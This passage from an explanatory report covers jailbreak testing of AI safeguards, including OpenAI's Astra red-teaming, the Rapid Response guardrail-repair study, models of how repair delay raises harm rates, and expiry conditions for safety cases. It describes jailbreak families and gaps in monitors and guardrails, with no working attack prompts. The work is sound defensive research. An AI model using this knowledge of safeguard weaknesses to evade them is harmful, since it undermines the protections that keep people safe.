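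Even within one developer's testing, retests with known attacks can also miss jailbreaks that a search for new ones finds. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI retested it on known jailbreaks and found "no material regressions". Known cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no successful exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. But a search for new techniques found other jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

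Outside testers don't always find more than the developer does. Four private red-teaming companies attacked Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The companies could see which layer had blocked an attack, but many of OpenAI's testers could also read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. OpenAI also had much more computing power. One part of its automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on one chip, not counting the models that wrote the attacks.

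### Repairing a defence after a new attack

If attackers will eventually find a way through, the risk depends heavily on how quickly the developer can close it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a few examples of a new attack are enough to block others like it. They used six kinds of jailbreak, including ciphers, nested scenarios and conversations that escalate gradually. For each kind, they took one successful example and had a language model write about 1,000 similar prompts. They then trained a guardrail on these prompts and harmless ones.

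This cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, averaged over three models. Success on variants left out of training, such as a cipher attack that used a different code, fell by 93.6%. Most of the benefit came from the generated prompts. The retrained guardrail let through about 12% of attacks without them and about 1.3% with them, averaged over both test sets. It refused only slightly more ordinary prompts than before.

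The results also depended on the kind of repair. A filter that looked for patterns in the text blocked familiar attacks very well after seeing one example, but did much worse on the variants. A developer who retested only the original attack could easily have wrongly concluded that the filter stopped the variants too.

These are good results for variants of a known method, but they don't measure protection against an unseen family of attacks, because the guardrail had an example of every technique in the test. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the repair works might design new attacks around it. Their approach depends on noticing successful attacks, so they consider it better suited to harms that build up over many answers. If a single answer could cause a disaster, repairing the guardrail afterwards may be too late.

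Developers have since made rapid repair routine. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a round-the-clock rapid-response programme but doesn't state how long repairs take. The UK AI Security Institute says some safeguards have improved partly because universal jailbreaks are found and repaired faster.

After a repair, the developer also needs a new risk estimate. They can run the new attack method on the old version to measure how often it worked before the repair, and run it with variants on the repaired version to measure how often it still works. They need to rerun the older attacks too, since training a detector on one family of attacks can make it worse at catching others, as Tehabsim and colleagues found. They also need a random sample of recent attacks to estimate how common the new method has become.

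### What each day of delay adds

Suppose 1% of attack attempts normally succeed. A new method then appears that makes up 5% of attempts, succeeds 40% of the time and stays open for 6 days of a 30-day month. While it is open, the failure rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%.

If the number of attempts is the same every day and the rate returns to 1% after the repair, the monthly failure rate is

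(24/30) × 1% + (6/30) × 2.95% = 1.39%.

Each day of delay adds 0.065 percentage points to the monthly rate, which would be about 1.07% with a repair after one day and 2.95% with no repair. With 100,000 attempts a month, the six-day delay causes 390 extra harmful answers.

But a successful method's share of attempts will probably grow, because other attackers will copy it. Suppose its share starts at 5% and grows by 5 percentage points a day until the repair. The table compares the monthly failure rates.

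| Days until repair | Share stays at 5% | Share grows by 5 points a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07% | 1.07% |
| 3 | 1.20% | 1.39% |
| 6 | 1.39% | 2.37% |
| 10 | 1.65% | 4.58% |

Repairing the system in three days instead of six halves the extra risk if the share is constant, and removes about 70% of it if the share grows, because the last days before the repair then add the most risk. A quick partial repair may therefore prevent more harm than a complete one that takes a week longer.

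A repair may also let some variants through. If it reduces their success rate by a factor of 15, as in the tests on unseen variants, a method that worked 40% of the time would still work about 2.7% of the time. If attackers switched entirely to variants, the monthly rate in the original example, with the share constant at 5%, would rise from 1.39% to 1.46%. The delay matters much more than the leftover weakness here, but the leftover weakness would matter more if attackers found a variant that the repair hardly affected.

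The six days include the time before the developer knows about the method. Monitors that track changes in traffic may not help at a 5% share, since some detect a change only at a much larger share. The developer may therefore have to learn of the method from outsiders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them. They say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, so a better reporting system could shorten the delay even if repairs got no faster.

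A monthly average also doesn't show what one determined person could do. During the six open days, someone who made five independent attempts with the new method would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If a request is dangerous enough, a developer should care more about that figure than about 1.39%.

### Writing an expiry condition

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The safeguards chapter of the Astra system card is similar, publicly summarizing an internal report that OpenAI's leaders used in deciding that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The chapter names the disasters OpenAI wants to prevent, such as a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, and describes the attacks tested and some of the effort behind them.

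Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests of Astra came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. The difference between the refusal rates on the two halves estimates how much protection Astra loses against a new source of attacks. It would probably lose more against a new family of attacks.

A safety case could go further and state which events would make its estimate invalid. The table gives a hypothetical example with invented numbers.

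| Part of the case | Example claim | Event that ends the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Families covered | At most 1% of attempts succeed across 20 named families | The success rate in a random sample of recent attacks is clearly above 1% |
| Gap on held-out families | At most 12% of attempts succeed on any family left out of training | A new family gets harmful answers to at least 10 of 50 test requests |
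| Effort tested | Five independent teams found no universal jailbreak in 40 hours each | Anyone finds one in less than 40 hours |
| Speed of repair | The developer repairs serious jailbreaks within three days | A serious jailbreak stays open for longer |
| System tested | One version of the model, guardrail and settings | The developer changes any of them |

One objection is that real conditions may be too vague to trigger expiry or revision. OpenAI says it wants universal jailbreaks to be hard enough to discover that "an attacker would need to spend considerable time and effort", which could mean seven hours or seven months. OpenAI also gets to decide which regressions are material when it uses the phrase "no material regressions".

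Loosely worded conditions can still have consequences. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. "Many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation, but OpenAI decided that Astra met the condition and delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. However, that condition was about what the model could do, and OpenAI applied it to its own model. A developer under more commercial pressure might interpret similar wording differently.

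A numerical condition is less open to interpretation. If the condition is at least 10 harmful answers to 50 requests, a new method with a true success rate of 40% would trigger it in 99.9% of tests, one with a rate of 12% in about 7%, and one with a rate of 5% almost never. The developer can calculate these chances before release and adjust the threshold if false alarms would be too expensive. To keep the test fair, they would have to choose the requests, the judge and the number of attempts per request in advance.

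However, a precise condition such as "anyone finds a universal jailbreak" would be useless. Every system the UK institute had tested by the end of 2025 would have met it, so developers would either withdraw all their models or ignore the condition. The example therefore specifies a number of hours. Strict cutoffs can also separate jailbreaks that are almost equally dangerous. One that works on 74% of requests isn't universal by FAR.AI's definition, but it would be nearly as useful to an attacker as one that is. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common jailbreak rating system, which might help developers grade such cases consistently.

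A condition for withdrawing an estimate also has no effect if nobody checks whether it has been met. A developer who stops searching for jailbreaks will find fewer reasons to withdraw an estimate. A fixed end date, perhaps 90 days after testing, can address this by making the estimate lapse unless someone repeats the tests with current attacks. The right period depends on how quickly methods change, but a date doesn't require anyone to judge whether a new attack is serious enough to justify withdrawing the estimate.
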